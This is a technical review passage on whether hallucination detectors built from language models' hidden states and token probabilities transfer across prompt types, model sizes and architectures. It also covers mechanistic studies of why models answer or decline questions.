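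In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this transfer. They trained linear probes on SQuAD passages with Gemma 2, and the probes were 85% to 90% accurate on new SQuAD questions. They then tested the probes on short prompts that ask for a named actor's age. Some of the names belong to celebrities, such as Gerard Butler, and others are random combinations, such as Tania Scott. The prompt doesn't give the age, so a model can answer only from memory.

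The SQuAD probes did badly on the celebrity prompts. At the later of the two layers tested, they did well on equations with an unknown variable, where the prompt lacks the needed information, as in SQuAD. Detectors trained on the celebrity prompts were more than 80% accurate, so the model represents the difference between the two groups of names, but the SQuAD probes mostly fail to detect it.

This is some evidence for separate signals, but the scores are accuracies at a fixed cut-off, which may be wrong for a new kind of prompt. The probes' transfer also varied a lot between training samples. Heindrich and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break hidden states into simpler components. A few of the components they selected on SQuAD worked fairly well on the celebrity prompts.

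In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) learned directions from questions with passages and tested them on SelfAware, whose questions have none. Adjusting the cut-offs raised the F1 scores from between 0.46 and 0.57 to between 0.71 and 0.79. On CREPE, a set of questions with false assumptions, it raised them from between 0.36 and 0.46 to about 0.60.

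These directions may reflect the model's tendency to decline more than whether an answer is missing. Lavi and colleagues selected each direction by how strongly it made the model start writing the word "unanswerable". At full strength, the directions made models decline 97% of unanswerable questions, but also 95% of answerable ones. A model may tend to decline SelfAware's philosophical questions for reasons other than gaps in its memory.

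Direct tests of detectors that look for wrong answers are just as scarce. Orgad and colleagues tested HotpotQA with and without its supporting documents, but they list only the closed-book version among the datasets with successful transfer. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) reports average transfer scores of only 0.51 to 0.53 between closed-book questions and questions with passages, although the questions differed as well as the context.

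Detectors that need no training can't overfit to one kind of error, so they offer another comparison. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) found that semantic entropy was the best of their measures on closed-book questions but did poorly when the passage contradicted itself, contradicted known facts or lacked the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B and self-contradictory passages, it scored 0.47, while a measure combining each token's probability with the model's attention to the prompt scored 0.72. Hajji and colleagues suggest that a model's answers vary when it lacks a fact but stay consistent when the passage is contradictory. They tuned the attention measure on the same benchmarks, which favours it but doesn't explain why semantic entropy works on one kind of error and fails on the other.

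A more direct test could ask about both well-known and invented people, with passages that either state the answer or omit it. A detector trained on closed-book questions would be detecting unfamiliar names if it flagged correct answers about invented people that the model had copied from the passage. A detector trained on questions with passages would be detecting only that the passage lacked the answer if it flagged correct answers about well-known people that the model had recalled from memory.

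## Testing transfer across model sizes and architectures

If ungrounded generation has a general internal sign, it should appear in many models and not only in the one where researchers found it. Researchers test this with three quite different experiments, all of which can pass for transfer across models:

| Experiment | Whose hidden states the detector reads | Retrained for each writer? | What success shows |
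|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained recipe | The writer's | Yes | Each model has some usable signal |
| Observer | Those of another model that reads the writer's text | No | The text gives a reader enough to detect errors |
| Moved detector | The writer's | No | The models' signals take a similar form |

Retraining a hallucination detector on each model is the easiest transfer test to pass, because the detector could rely on confidence in one model and question difficulty in another, and the training method would still seem to work in both.

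Moving a detector is the hardest test, and it can fail even between models that work in exactly the same way. Suppose someone rotates the space of a model's hidden states and adjusts its weights to compensate, so that the new model writes the same text as the old one, including the same hallucinations. If $h$ is a hidden state in the old model and $R$ is the rotation, the new model's hidden state is $Rh$. A probe with weights $w$ then computes

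$$w \cdot (Rh) = (R^\top w) \cdot h$$

Using the moved probe is equivalent to probing the old model along a different direction, $R^\top w$. After a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between this direction and $w$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. If hallucinated and sound answers have means two standard deviations apart, and the hidden states vary equally in every direction, the AUROC falls from 0.92 to about 0.51.

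Near-chance scores for a probe moved from one model to another are therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism. Researchers could make the test fairer by estimating the rotation $R$ from the two models' hidden states on ordinary text, without hallucination labels, and then testing the rotated probe $Rw$. Good transfer is stronger evidence that the models share something, but what they share could still be a representation of confidence or difficulty.

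### The same recipe in different models

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* tested the same detection method on five models. Each model wrote long answers to requests for facts, and Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to check details such as names, dates and citations. A human checker agreed with 84% of Claude's labels in a sample of 50. Linear probes trained to detect the unsupported details scored 0.820 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.838 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.848 for Mistral-Small-24B, 0.854 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 for Llama-3.3-70B. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the two Llama probes were trained on about 25,000 examples and the others on 2,000.

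In the two Llama models, the probes clearly beat confidence on long answers, where three measures of uncertainty scored between 0.71 and 0.76. The probes also did better on medical questions absent from the training data, scoring 0.856 and 0.873 against at most 0.67 for confidence. On short trivia answers, however, the 8B model's token-level uncertainty scored slightly higher than its probe (0.938 against 0.918). The trivia test used only questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, which probably made confidence unusually informative.

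The same study compared probes trained on long and short answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of trivia-trained probes on trivia. Trivia-trained probes had a larger gap on long answers, where they scored about 0.10 below the long-answer probes however many training examples they had. Long answers contain many kinds of detail, so a probe trained on them may have to learn features that are more widely useful.

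The probes also worked on mathematics, although their training data contained no labelled mathematical errors. They scored 0.845 and 0.864 for the two Llama models, compared with 0.852 and 0.793 for semantic entropy. The study treats this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general. But it scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, and this maximum tends to be higher in longer solutions. Hard problems often need long solutions, so some of the apparent transfer could come from length.

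Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared sizes within one family by training probes in three Qwen3 models. The models answered trivia (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice medical exam questions (MedQA). Mrykhin and Malykh also built a stronger detector by inserting a few trainable vectors into the input, without changing the model's weights.

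| Model | Detector | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Linear probe | 0.766 | 0.821 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 8B | Linear probe | 0.762 | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| Qwen3 32B | Linear probe | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | With added vectors | 0.793 | 0.879 | 0.519 |
| Qwen3 8B | With added vectors | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.734 |
| Qwen3 32B | With added vectors | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.838 |

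Model size has no consistent effect on the linear probe's score, which barely changes on trivia, falls on mathematics and rises on medical questions as models grow. Each model also makes different mistakes, so the probes aren't tested on the same task. A large model's remaining errors in school mathematics may be harder to detect than a small model's.

The added vectors improve the 32B model's trivia score by 0.113, so a weak linear probe doesn't prove that a model lacks useful information. But the vectors also change how the model processes the text, so some of the signal may come from this new processing rather than from anything present when the model wrote its answer.

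The recipe also works in mixture-of-experts models. These replace each feed-forward block with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built a detector called InnerExpert that uses this routing. One of its inputs is the router's entropy,

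$$-\sum_i g_i \log g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the probability that the router assigns to expert $i$. The entropy is high when the router has no clear preference. Other inputs measure how evenly the answer has used the experts and how far the chosen experts' outputs agree. InnerExpert combines these with summaries of hidden states and attention.

Fonseca and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of two models, using questions about current news, and tested each detector on five datasets. The best version averaged 0.882 for OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses 8 of 64 experts for each token, and 0.912 for Gemma 4 26B, which uses 8 of 128 plus one that is always active.

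The individual routing signals behaved differently in the two models. Evenness of expert use scored 0.82 in Gemma but 0.60 in OLMoE. Router entropy scored 0.57 in OLMoE and 0.33 in Gemma, so high entropy went with hallucination in OLMoE and with sound answers in Gemma. The method worked in both models because each detector learned its own model's pattern, so success after retraining is weak evidence that the models share a sign of hallucination.

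Routing may not add much either. HaluNet, a detector that uses token probabilities and hidden states, scored 0.851 and 0.901 in the same tests. On two datasets, the models answered each question with and without supporting evidence, so a detector could score well partly by recognising whether the evidence was there.

OLMoE's perplexity results also call for caution. As a detector, perplexity scored only 0.172 on average, so the model had usually given hallucinated answers higher probabilities than correct ones. Reversing the measure would have beaten the best version of InnerExpert on two of the five datasets. Some simple property of the answers, perhaps their length, may therefore predict many of the labels. InnerExpert could be affected by length too, because it scores each answer by its highest-scoring token, and the baselines don't include answer length.

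A mixture-of-experts model is still a transformer, the attention-based design that all these models use, so the results don't show whether the recipe works in models without attention.

### Reading text that another model wrote

*Real-Time Detection* also tested whether a detector built on one model could find errors in text written by the other four. It used stronger detectors, which add small trainable adjustments (LoRA) to the layers below the probe. These detectors scored only slightly lower on other models' text than on text from the model they were built on. The source of the training text also made little difference. A detector built on Mistral-Small-24B performed about equally well whether it was trained on that model's answers or on Llama-3.1-8B's. The study concludes that the detectors mostly capture signs of factuality that don't depend on the model.

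Mrykhin and Malykh ran a similar test on trivia with the three Qwen3 models and Gemma 3 12B. Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was built on. But whichever model wrote the answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3 32B, the largest model. The size of the detector's underlying model therefore mattered more than whether that model had written the answer. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* also reports that its probes generalise to text from other models.

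These results may have little to do with how the generating models produced their text. A transformer computes each token's hidden state from that token and the ones before it, so a model that processes its own answer after the same prompt reproduces the hidden states it had during generation. A different model processing the same answer has different hidden states, which depend on the prompt and the finished text but not on the computation that produced the text.

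If one model has learned that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut and another guesses it, their answers are identical. An observer must therefore give both answers the same score, although only the guess is ungrounded. It can still detect many wrong answers, because it may have learned the right ones or may recognise a question that most models get wrong.

Fact-checking would explain why size matters so much. Larger models have usually learned more facts, so they should make better observers. Larger writers should also be harder to check, because they produce correct details that a smaller observer has never learned. *Real-Time Detection* found both patterns and suggests this explanation for the second. Its larger detectors also had more trainable LoRA parameters, which could account for some of their advantage. If the detectors instead relied mainly on the writer's uncertainty, the model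 that wrote the text should usually be the best detector of its errors, whatever its size.

Observers could also benefit because different models often fail on the same questions, as Ashuach and colleagues found. A detector that relies on this overlap may not work on other material. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of their datasets and tested them on the third, linear probes scored between 0.51 and 0.57. The version with added vectors scored 0.625 on trivia and at most 0.53 on the other two.

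### Observers that have the source text

An observer needs fewer facts when the prompt includes a source, because it can compare the response with the source. O'Neill and colleagues' probes for news summaries make use of this, as does *Grounding Probes*, which trained its detectors on RAGTruth. The detectors apply logistic regression to the observer's hidden states, averaged over all the tokens in the response at a layer near the middle of the model. Four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.879 to 0.894 on the combined text from all six writers.

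With the largest observer, the probe's scores for individual writers averaged 0.857, ranging from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. The pooled score is higher, at 0.894, because the writers' hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%.

All six models that generated the responses appeared in the training data, so the study also retrained the probes without each generator in turn. Because RAGTruth gives every source to all six generators, one version also removed the test prompts from the training data. The average change in performance was close to zero, and the estimated drop from leaving out a generator was at most about 0.02. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on one generator's style, although all six date from 2023 and could share patterns that later models lack.

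The observer's hidden states also contain more information about unsupported content than its answers do. *Grounding Probes* prompted each observer with a question about whether any part of the response was unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This method's results ranged from 0.418 to 0.728, far below the probes' results. The study tried only one prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap, but what the probes detect still counts as reading skill even if the model's answers don't reflect it.

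Transfer to HaluEval was uneven. Without further training, the probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on its questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which could explain the lower dialogue scores, but it does contain summaries, so a lack of examples would not explain the low scores there.

Answer length may explain the difference between questions and summaries. Length predicts hallucination on questions in both benchmarks, almost perfectly in HaluEval, but it hardly predicts hallucination in RAGTruth's summaries. A probe that had learned to flag long answers could therefore transfer well to HaluEval's questions and gain nothing on its summaries.

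On RAGTruth, comparing only responses of similar length lowers the largest observer's score from 0.894 to 0.881, so length is not the main signal there. But even a slight tendency to flag long answers could raise the score a lot on HaluEval's questions. Repeating the HaluEval test with answers of matched length would show how much of the high score remains.

*Grounding Probes* does not test transferring a probe from one observer model to another. It predicts that this would probably fail because the two models' hidden states use different coordinates.

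### Moving a trained detector to another model

*CHORD* tests whether probes transfer between three 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. Their hidden states have the same number of dimensions, so a probe trained on one model can run on another without conversion. The models answered questions from seven benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics, programming and software tool use. Three established kinds of probe did well on the model they were trained on but scored close to chance on the other two. In a related test on five pairs of models, classifiers trained on one model's raw hidden states scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on the other model.

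A rotation alone would cause this failure, but the models seem to differ by more than that. *CHORD* took 5,000 question-and-answer pairs and found the ten nearest neighbours of each in two models' hidden states. Only 3% to 11% of the neighbours were the same in both models, compared with 0.2% by chance. Rotating a space doesn't change which points are close together, so the neighbours would have been the same if the models differed only by a rotation. However, the models also wrote different answers to the same questions, which would reduce the overlap even if they represented text in the same way.

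*CHORD*'s remedy is to use relations between hidden states in place of the states alone. In its simplest version, the relation between tokens $t$ and $u$ at one layer is

$$R_{tu} = e^{-|t-u|/\tau}\, \lVert h_t - h_u \rVert$$

where $\tau$ controls how quickly the relation weakens as the tokens get further apart. Distances between hidden states survive a rotation, so this number would be the same in a rotated copy. *CHORD* uses these numbers as weights in an average of the hidden states, then trains a classifier on the average. After a move to another model, the classifier scored 0.62 to 0.67. A version that also related different layers and different parts of each hidden state scored 0.69 to 0.73. For comparison, perplexity scored about 0.63 and semantic entropy about 0.75.

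This transfer is hard to explain by rotation alone. The weights depend only on distances and positions, but the hidden states being averaged are still in each model's own coordinates. The classifier may be detecting something cruder than a shared direction, such as the overall size of the hidden states.

The full detector learns which relations matter. During training it repeatedly treats one of the training models as if it were new, and favours changes that improve detection there. *CHORD* tested it on eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, each time leaving the target model's whole family out of training. It also ran a separate test that kept the model the same and left out one benchmark. These are the average AUROCs:

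| What is new in the test | *CHORD* | Ordinary probes | Best untrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | 0.804 | 0.50–0.52 | 0.715 |
| Benchmark | 0.780 | 0.64–0.68 | 0.715 |

The untrained method, InterrogateLLM, reconstructs the question from the answer and checks whether it matches the original. *CHORD* beat it on every combination of target model and benchmark. After training only on Llama and Ministral models, *CHORD* scored 0.809 on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It also transferred between groups of small, medium and large models, with average scores from 0.766 to 0.785.

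This is the strongest evidence in these studies that something in models' hidden states transfers from one model to another, but the result depends heavily on the training method. Without the step that imitates new models, the score falls from 0.804 to 0.727, and without the relational attention it falls to 0.708, slightly below InterrogateLLM.

It is also unclear what transfers. The test on new model families uses the same seven benchmarks for training and testing, so a detector that had learned which questions are hard in each benchmark would transfer well between families. *CHORD*'s good score on new benchmarks makes this less likely to explain the whole result, but none of its baselines predicts errors from the question alone. Its labels also count explicit refusals as truthful, and refusals may look similar in many models.

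### Moving a detector that reads token probabilities

Detectors based on output probabilities avoid mismatched coordinates because probabilities use the same scale in every model. LOS-Net uses the probabilities of each token the model wrote and of the most likely alternatives. GURI, introduced in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, adds the identity of each candidate token. It gives each token's text a fixed random vector that is the same for all models, so the detector can recognise particular words but starts with no information about their meaning.

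The study tested both detectors on three question sets and three models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The question sets were HotpotQA and TriviaQA without passages, and Natural Questions with passages. The table shows the results averaged by what changed between training and testing.

| What changed | Confidence | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Model | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
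| Dataset, both without passages | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Dataset, one with passages | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Model and dataset, both without passages | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Model and dataset, one with passages | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

LOS-Net's results show that common coordinates are not enough for transfer between models. Its average score falls from 0.74 to 0.57 when only the model changes, which is lower than the score for simple confidence. Models may spread probability over alternatives in different ways, so a pattern that accompanies errors in one model can accompany correct answers in another. For example, LOS-Net scored 0.44 when moved from Llama to Gemma on HotpotQA.

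GURI loses less performance than confidence does when the model changes, and it outperforms confidence in 17 of 18 such transfers. It also transfers better between models than between questions with and without passages.

GURI's pattern of scores is what we would expect if it had learned which words go with errors in a particular dataset. Different models tend to answer the same questions in similar ways, so those words would still help detect errors when the model changes but not when the dataset does. Refusals may be one example, because the study labels a refusal as a hallucination unless it happens to contain the reference answer. A classifier given only the text of the answers would help test this explanation.

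When both the model and the dataset changed, GURI did no better on average than the target model's confidence, even between the two sets of closed-book questions. *CHORD* tested new models and new benchmarks separately, so it is unknown whether its relational signal would still work if both changed at once.

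## Looking for a shared cause inside the model

A detector can transfer well even if the signal it uses plays no part in producing false answers. To find out whether a single process produces hallucinations, researchers have to trace how a model arrives at an answer and then interfere with the steps.

### A common cause in training

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations do have a common cause, but they locate it in how developers train and grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p$ points on average, while declining earns none, so a model does best by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns

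$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points, and a model that is 60% sure should decline.

They also expect models to make errors before any grading takes place. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in the training text, so it has to memorise each one. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

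These pressures act on what a model writes, regardless of how the model computed it. A model asked for a birthday it never learned might pick a common date or give the birthday of someone with a similar name. Both guesses get the same score, so training can favour guessing without favouring a particular method.

### Recognising a name

One proposed mechanism depends on whether the model recognises the subject of a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports features in Google's Gemma 2 that respond to known entities and suppress refusals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this account, the model declines by default and recognising a name switches the refusal off, so it hallucinates when it recognises the name but lacks the fact the question asks for.

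Models seem to differ in whether they decline by default, so misplaced familiarity may not be a shared cause of many closed-book hallucinations. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked three small models 784 factual questions, many about events after their training data ended. When Llama 3.2 3B did not correctly answer a question about these later events, it declined 97.5% of the time. Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third of the time and otherwise gave a wrong answer.

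Kazei concludes that Qwen answers by default and declines only when something, apparently a recent date, triggers a refusal. Such a model can hallucinate without mistaking an unknown name for a known one. The difference between models probably comes from training. Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to get confidently wrong, and Kazei found no such step in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma.

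### Components that push towards answering

A broader mechanism might control whether a model answers, whatever the reason for its uncertainty. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, searched ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for such a mechanism, using answerable and unanswerable questions from KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.

They measured a model's inclination to answer just before it writes its first token:

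$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

Here $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token $t$ after prompt $x$, $A$ contains tokens that begin replies such as "I don't know", and $C$ contains all other tokens. A positive $\Delta$ means the model leans towards answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the models then did 97.6% of the time. $\Delta$ was positive on more than a quarter of unanswerable questions.

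Each attention head and feed-forward block adds its output to the hidden state, so $\Delta$ is roughly a sum of their contributions. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they continued the training twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close them all. They kept the components whose gates stayed closed or open despite this pressure.

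A median of 5.2% of components passed this test. Nguyen and colleagues call those whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting" and those whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting". The commitment-promoting components tend to come in earlier layers. They infer that a model builds up a tendency to answer, which later components counteract, but often not enough to reverse it.

They then amplified each group to as much as three times its normal strength. These are the average error rates:

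| Intervention | Declines an answerable question | Answers an unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify commitment-promoting components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify abstention-promoting components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

The components clearly affect behaviour, but the mean of the two error rates stays between 30.6% and 31.4%. Amplifying the components therefore changes how often a model answers without improving its selection of when to answer.

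Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered the AUROC of $\Delta$ for separating answerable from unanswerable questions by 0.17 on average. Removing the same number of random components lowered it by 0.07, and removing the abstention-promoting components lowered it by 0.03.

This is because a gate stays open if its component contributes more to answering when the question is answerable, and closed if it contributes more when the question is unanswerable. The abstention-promoting components may therefore make the model less likely to answer in general, but it is doubtful that they are a correction, because nothing in how they were selected suggests that they have a stronger effect when the answer is missing.

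The circuit also works as a detector. A small network trained on the contributions of the circuit's components scored 0.864 on average, compared with 0.782 for $\Delta$ alone and 0.757 for a network trained on the same number of other components. HaMI, a detector that reads whole hidden states, scored 0.838. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the network unchanged to HotpotQA and SelfAware, it was on average 6.9 percentage points more accurate than $\Delta$.

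These new datasets resemble the old ones, though. HotpotQA has multi-step questions like MuSiQue's, and SelfAware, like KUQ, contains questions that nobody can answer. The transfer could also come partly from vocabulary, which Kamiński and colleagues found to be a shortcut in both SelfAware and KUQ. A stronger test would locate the components while the model answers from passages, then remove them while it answers from memory.

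### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Nguyen and colleagues leave out wrong answers to answerable questions. Some of these errors, such as the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, seem to come from the same process as correct recall. Cheang and colleagues distinguished such errors from made-up answers about unfamiliar people by measuring how much each answer depends on the subject's name.

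The researchers stopped the tokens after the name from attending to it and measured how far the model's output probabilities changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

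Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers on measures not used in this labelling. Corrupting the hidden states of the name, or of the last token, changed the output in similar ways for both kinds of answer. By layer 25, the last-token states of different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did those of different associated hallucinations. For unassociated hallucinations the average was about 0.5, probably because the prompts' shared wording dominated when little information about the subject reached the last token.

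Here are the AUROCs for separating each kind of hallucination from correct answers in LLaMA:

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden state of the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

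The method in the last row uses nothing from inside the model, yet it comes within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated hallucinations. The probes may therefore be detecting, in large part, that the subject is obscure. On associated hallucinations, where confidence and page views are useless, the last-token probe still scores 0.69, so the hidden states hold some further information. Scores on associated hallucinations are low partly because the labelling selects errors that depend on the subject, as correct answers do.

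Training a model to refuse questions gave a similar result. After Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to refuse questions that led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained instead on questions that led to associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% even of new questions of the same kind.

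Errors of the associated kind made up about 29% of hallucinations about the most viewed subjects and 1% of those about the least viewed. A benchmark full of obscure names will therefore overstate how well a detector works on the subjects people usually ask about.

### Making an association stronger

Real questions differ in many ways besides the strength of an association. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled that strength directly by inventing 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on half the people and used others to test hallucination detection.

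All the detectors got worse as $\rho$ rose, including linear probes on hidden states, and most did badly at $\rho = 0.9$. A simple calculation explains the loss for detectors that use confidence. If there are $k$ cities and the model has learned the surname rule, it should give an unknown person's most likely city a probability of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

With 100 cities, this probability is 0.01 when $\rho = 0$ and 0.90 when $\rho = 0.9$. The probability for a memorised person is close to 1 in either case, so most of the gap that a detector could use disappears when $\rho = 0.9$. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel regression, a simpler kind of model. Kernel regression can memorise every training example and still make confident predictions about new cases wherever the association is strong.

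This is good evidence that a common cause in training need not leave a common internal sign. Every version of the model was trained the same way and had learned nothing about the person. Only the association changed, and the hallucinations became harder to detect. Larger models were no better at refusing questions about unknown people when the association was strong.

These answers are less clearly ungrounded. If the unknown people follow the same surname rule, the model's guess is right about nine times in ten at $\rho = 0.9$, and what it learned in training supports that guess. A model may have no single sign of ungrounded generation, partly because training can support an answer more or less strongly.

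Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in existing models, using SimpleQA's factual questions. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the names in a question and the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap rose, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 became more confident and more consistent. For two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, detection steadily worsened, and most detectors were barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest. This evidence is only correlational, but it agrees with the controlled experiment.

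### Errors despite knowledge

A model can also answer a question wrongly when it has learned the facts needed to answer it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question gives a biography that fits two similar scientists, adds a fact that rules one of them out, and asks which scientist is being described. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. In 36% to 80% of these errors, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the facts needed to choose between the two scientists.

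When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no setting had an error rate above 3.4%. The models could therefore make the comparison, but they often failed to use the right fact from memory. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so fame doesn't explain the failures. The researchers suspect that narrower associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, are responsible. They call their evidence behavioural because they could not observe the models' internal processing.

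Detectors did poorly on these errors. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.657, the ICR Probe 0.569 and semantic entropy 0.528. This is partly due to the format, because a blind guess between two names is right half the time.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two kinds of error for ordinary trivia. They asked a model each question six times. If it never gave the right answer, they attributed its error to ignorance. If it was right every time, they asked again with a different prompt and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. For example, Llama-3.1-8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and accurate.

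The changed prompts produced errors on 4% to 24% of the questions whose answers the models knew. Adding an instruction to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of these errors, but at most 3.2% of errors from ignorance. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *HACK* by steering the hidden states towards those of correct answers, which corrected 13% to 21% of errors made despite knowledge and 5% to 7% of errors from ignorance.

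The two kinds of error need different remedies, but this doesn't prove that different processes produced them. The researchers chose the known questions because the model reliably answers them under an ordinary prompt, so almost anything that offsets the changed prompt might restore the right answer. But no change of prompt or hidden state can recover a fact the model never learned.

Probes give more direct evidence about the model's state when it makes an error. In the 2024 study, linear classifiers had to distinguish three cases from the model's hidden states, namely correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. Their accuracy was about 50% under the milder prompts and 60% to 70% when the prompt contained false worked examples, compared with 33% for guessing. The hidden states therefore differ somewhat between the cases, although the classifiers may recognise ignorance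 partly from the difficulty of the questions.

In *HACK*, probes that distinguished correct answers from errors the model made despite knowing the answer lost less than five percentage points of accuracy when applied to a different kind of prompt. These errors may therefore have something in common, at least within one model and one dataset. Low confidence alone can't be what they share, because the model was highly confident in 9% to 43% of them by the measures Simhi and colleagues used.

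### Detecting an invention and preventing it

If a detector detects the process that produces hallucinations, changing what it detects should change how often they occur. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 2B with 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly, yet the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

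The probe is applied before the model answers, so its perfect score measures how well it classifies questions. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference between the two sets' average hidden states, the model refused less often and invented more. A direction can therefore detect invented names perfectly and still have the wrong effect on the answers.

They built another direction from the model's output weights, where each word has a vector that raises its probability. They averaged the vectors of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The". Adding this direction cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% without causing any refusals on the 50 real questions. They built a refusal direction in the same way, from words such as "cannot", and found a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the two. The similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.20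 in four models, which they interpret as a stable gap between detection and control.

The word lists explain most of that stability. The cautious direction averages five words and subtracts five others, and the refusal direction does the same with four and four. Both add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If the vectors for different words were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity would be

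$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}-\tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

in any model. The behavioural results are better evidence of a gap than the angle is. Galeone and colleagues themselves find that the angle can't predict what they can steer. They had full control over whether the model put code markers around its output, but even there, the direction learned from hidden states was nearly perpendicular to the one that worked.

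Combining the cautious and refusal directions raised refusals from 40% to 73% on questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on subtler inventions. It caused one new refusal or error on 55 real questions. The researchers chose the mixture using only 20 invented and 20 real questions, and the cautious direction alone did almost as well on those, so it is unclear how much adding the refusal direction helps.

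Kazei asked what such steering controls. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the last token of the prompt distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best predictor based on the question. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state made 97% of previously wrong replies begin with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of". Only 30% were refusals, and the others gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without editing its hidden states, produced refusals about as often.

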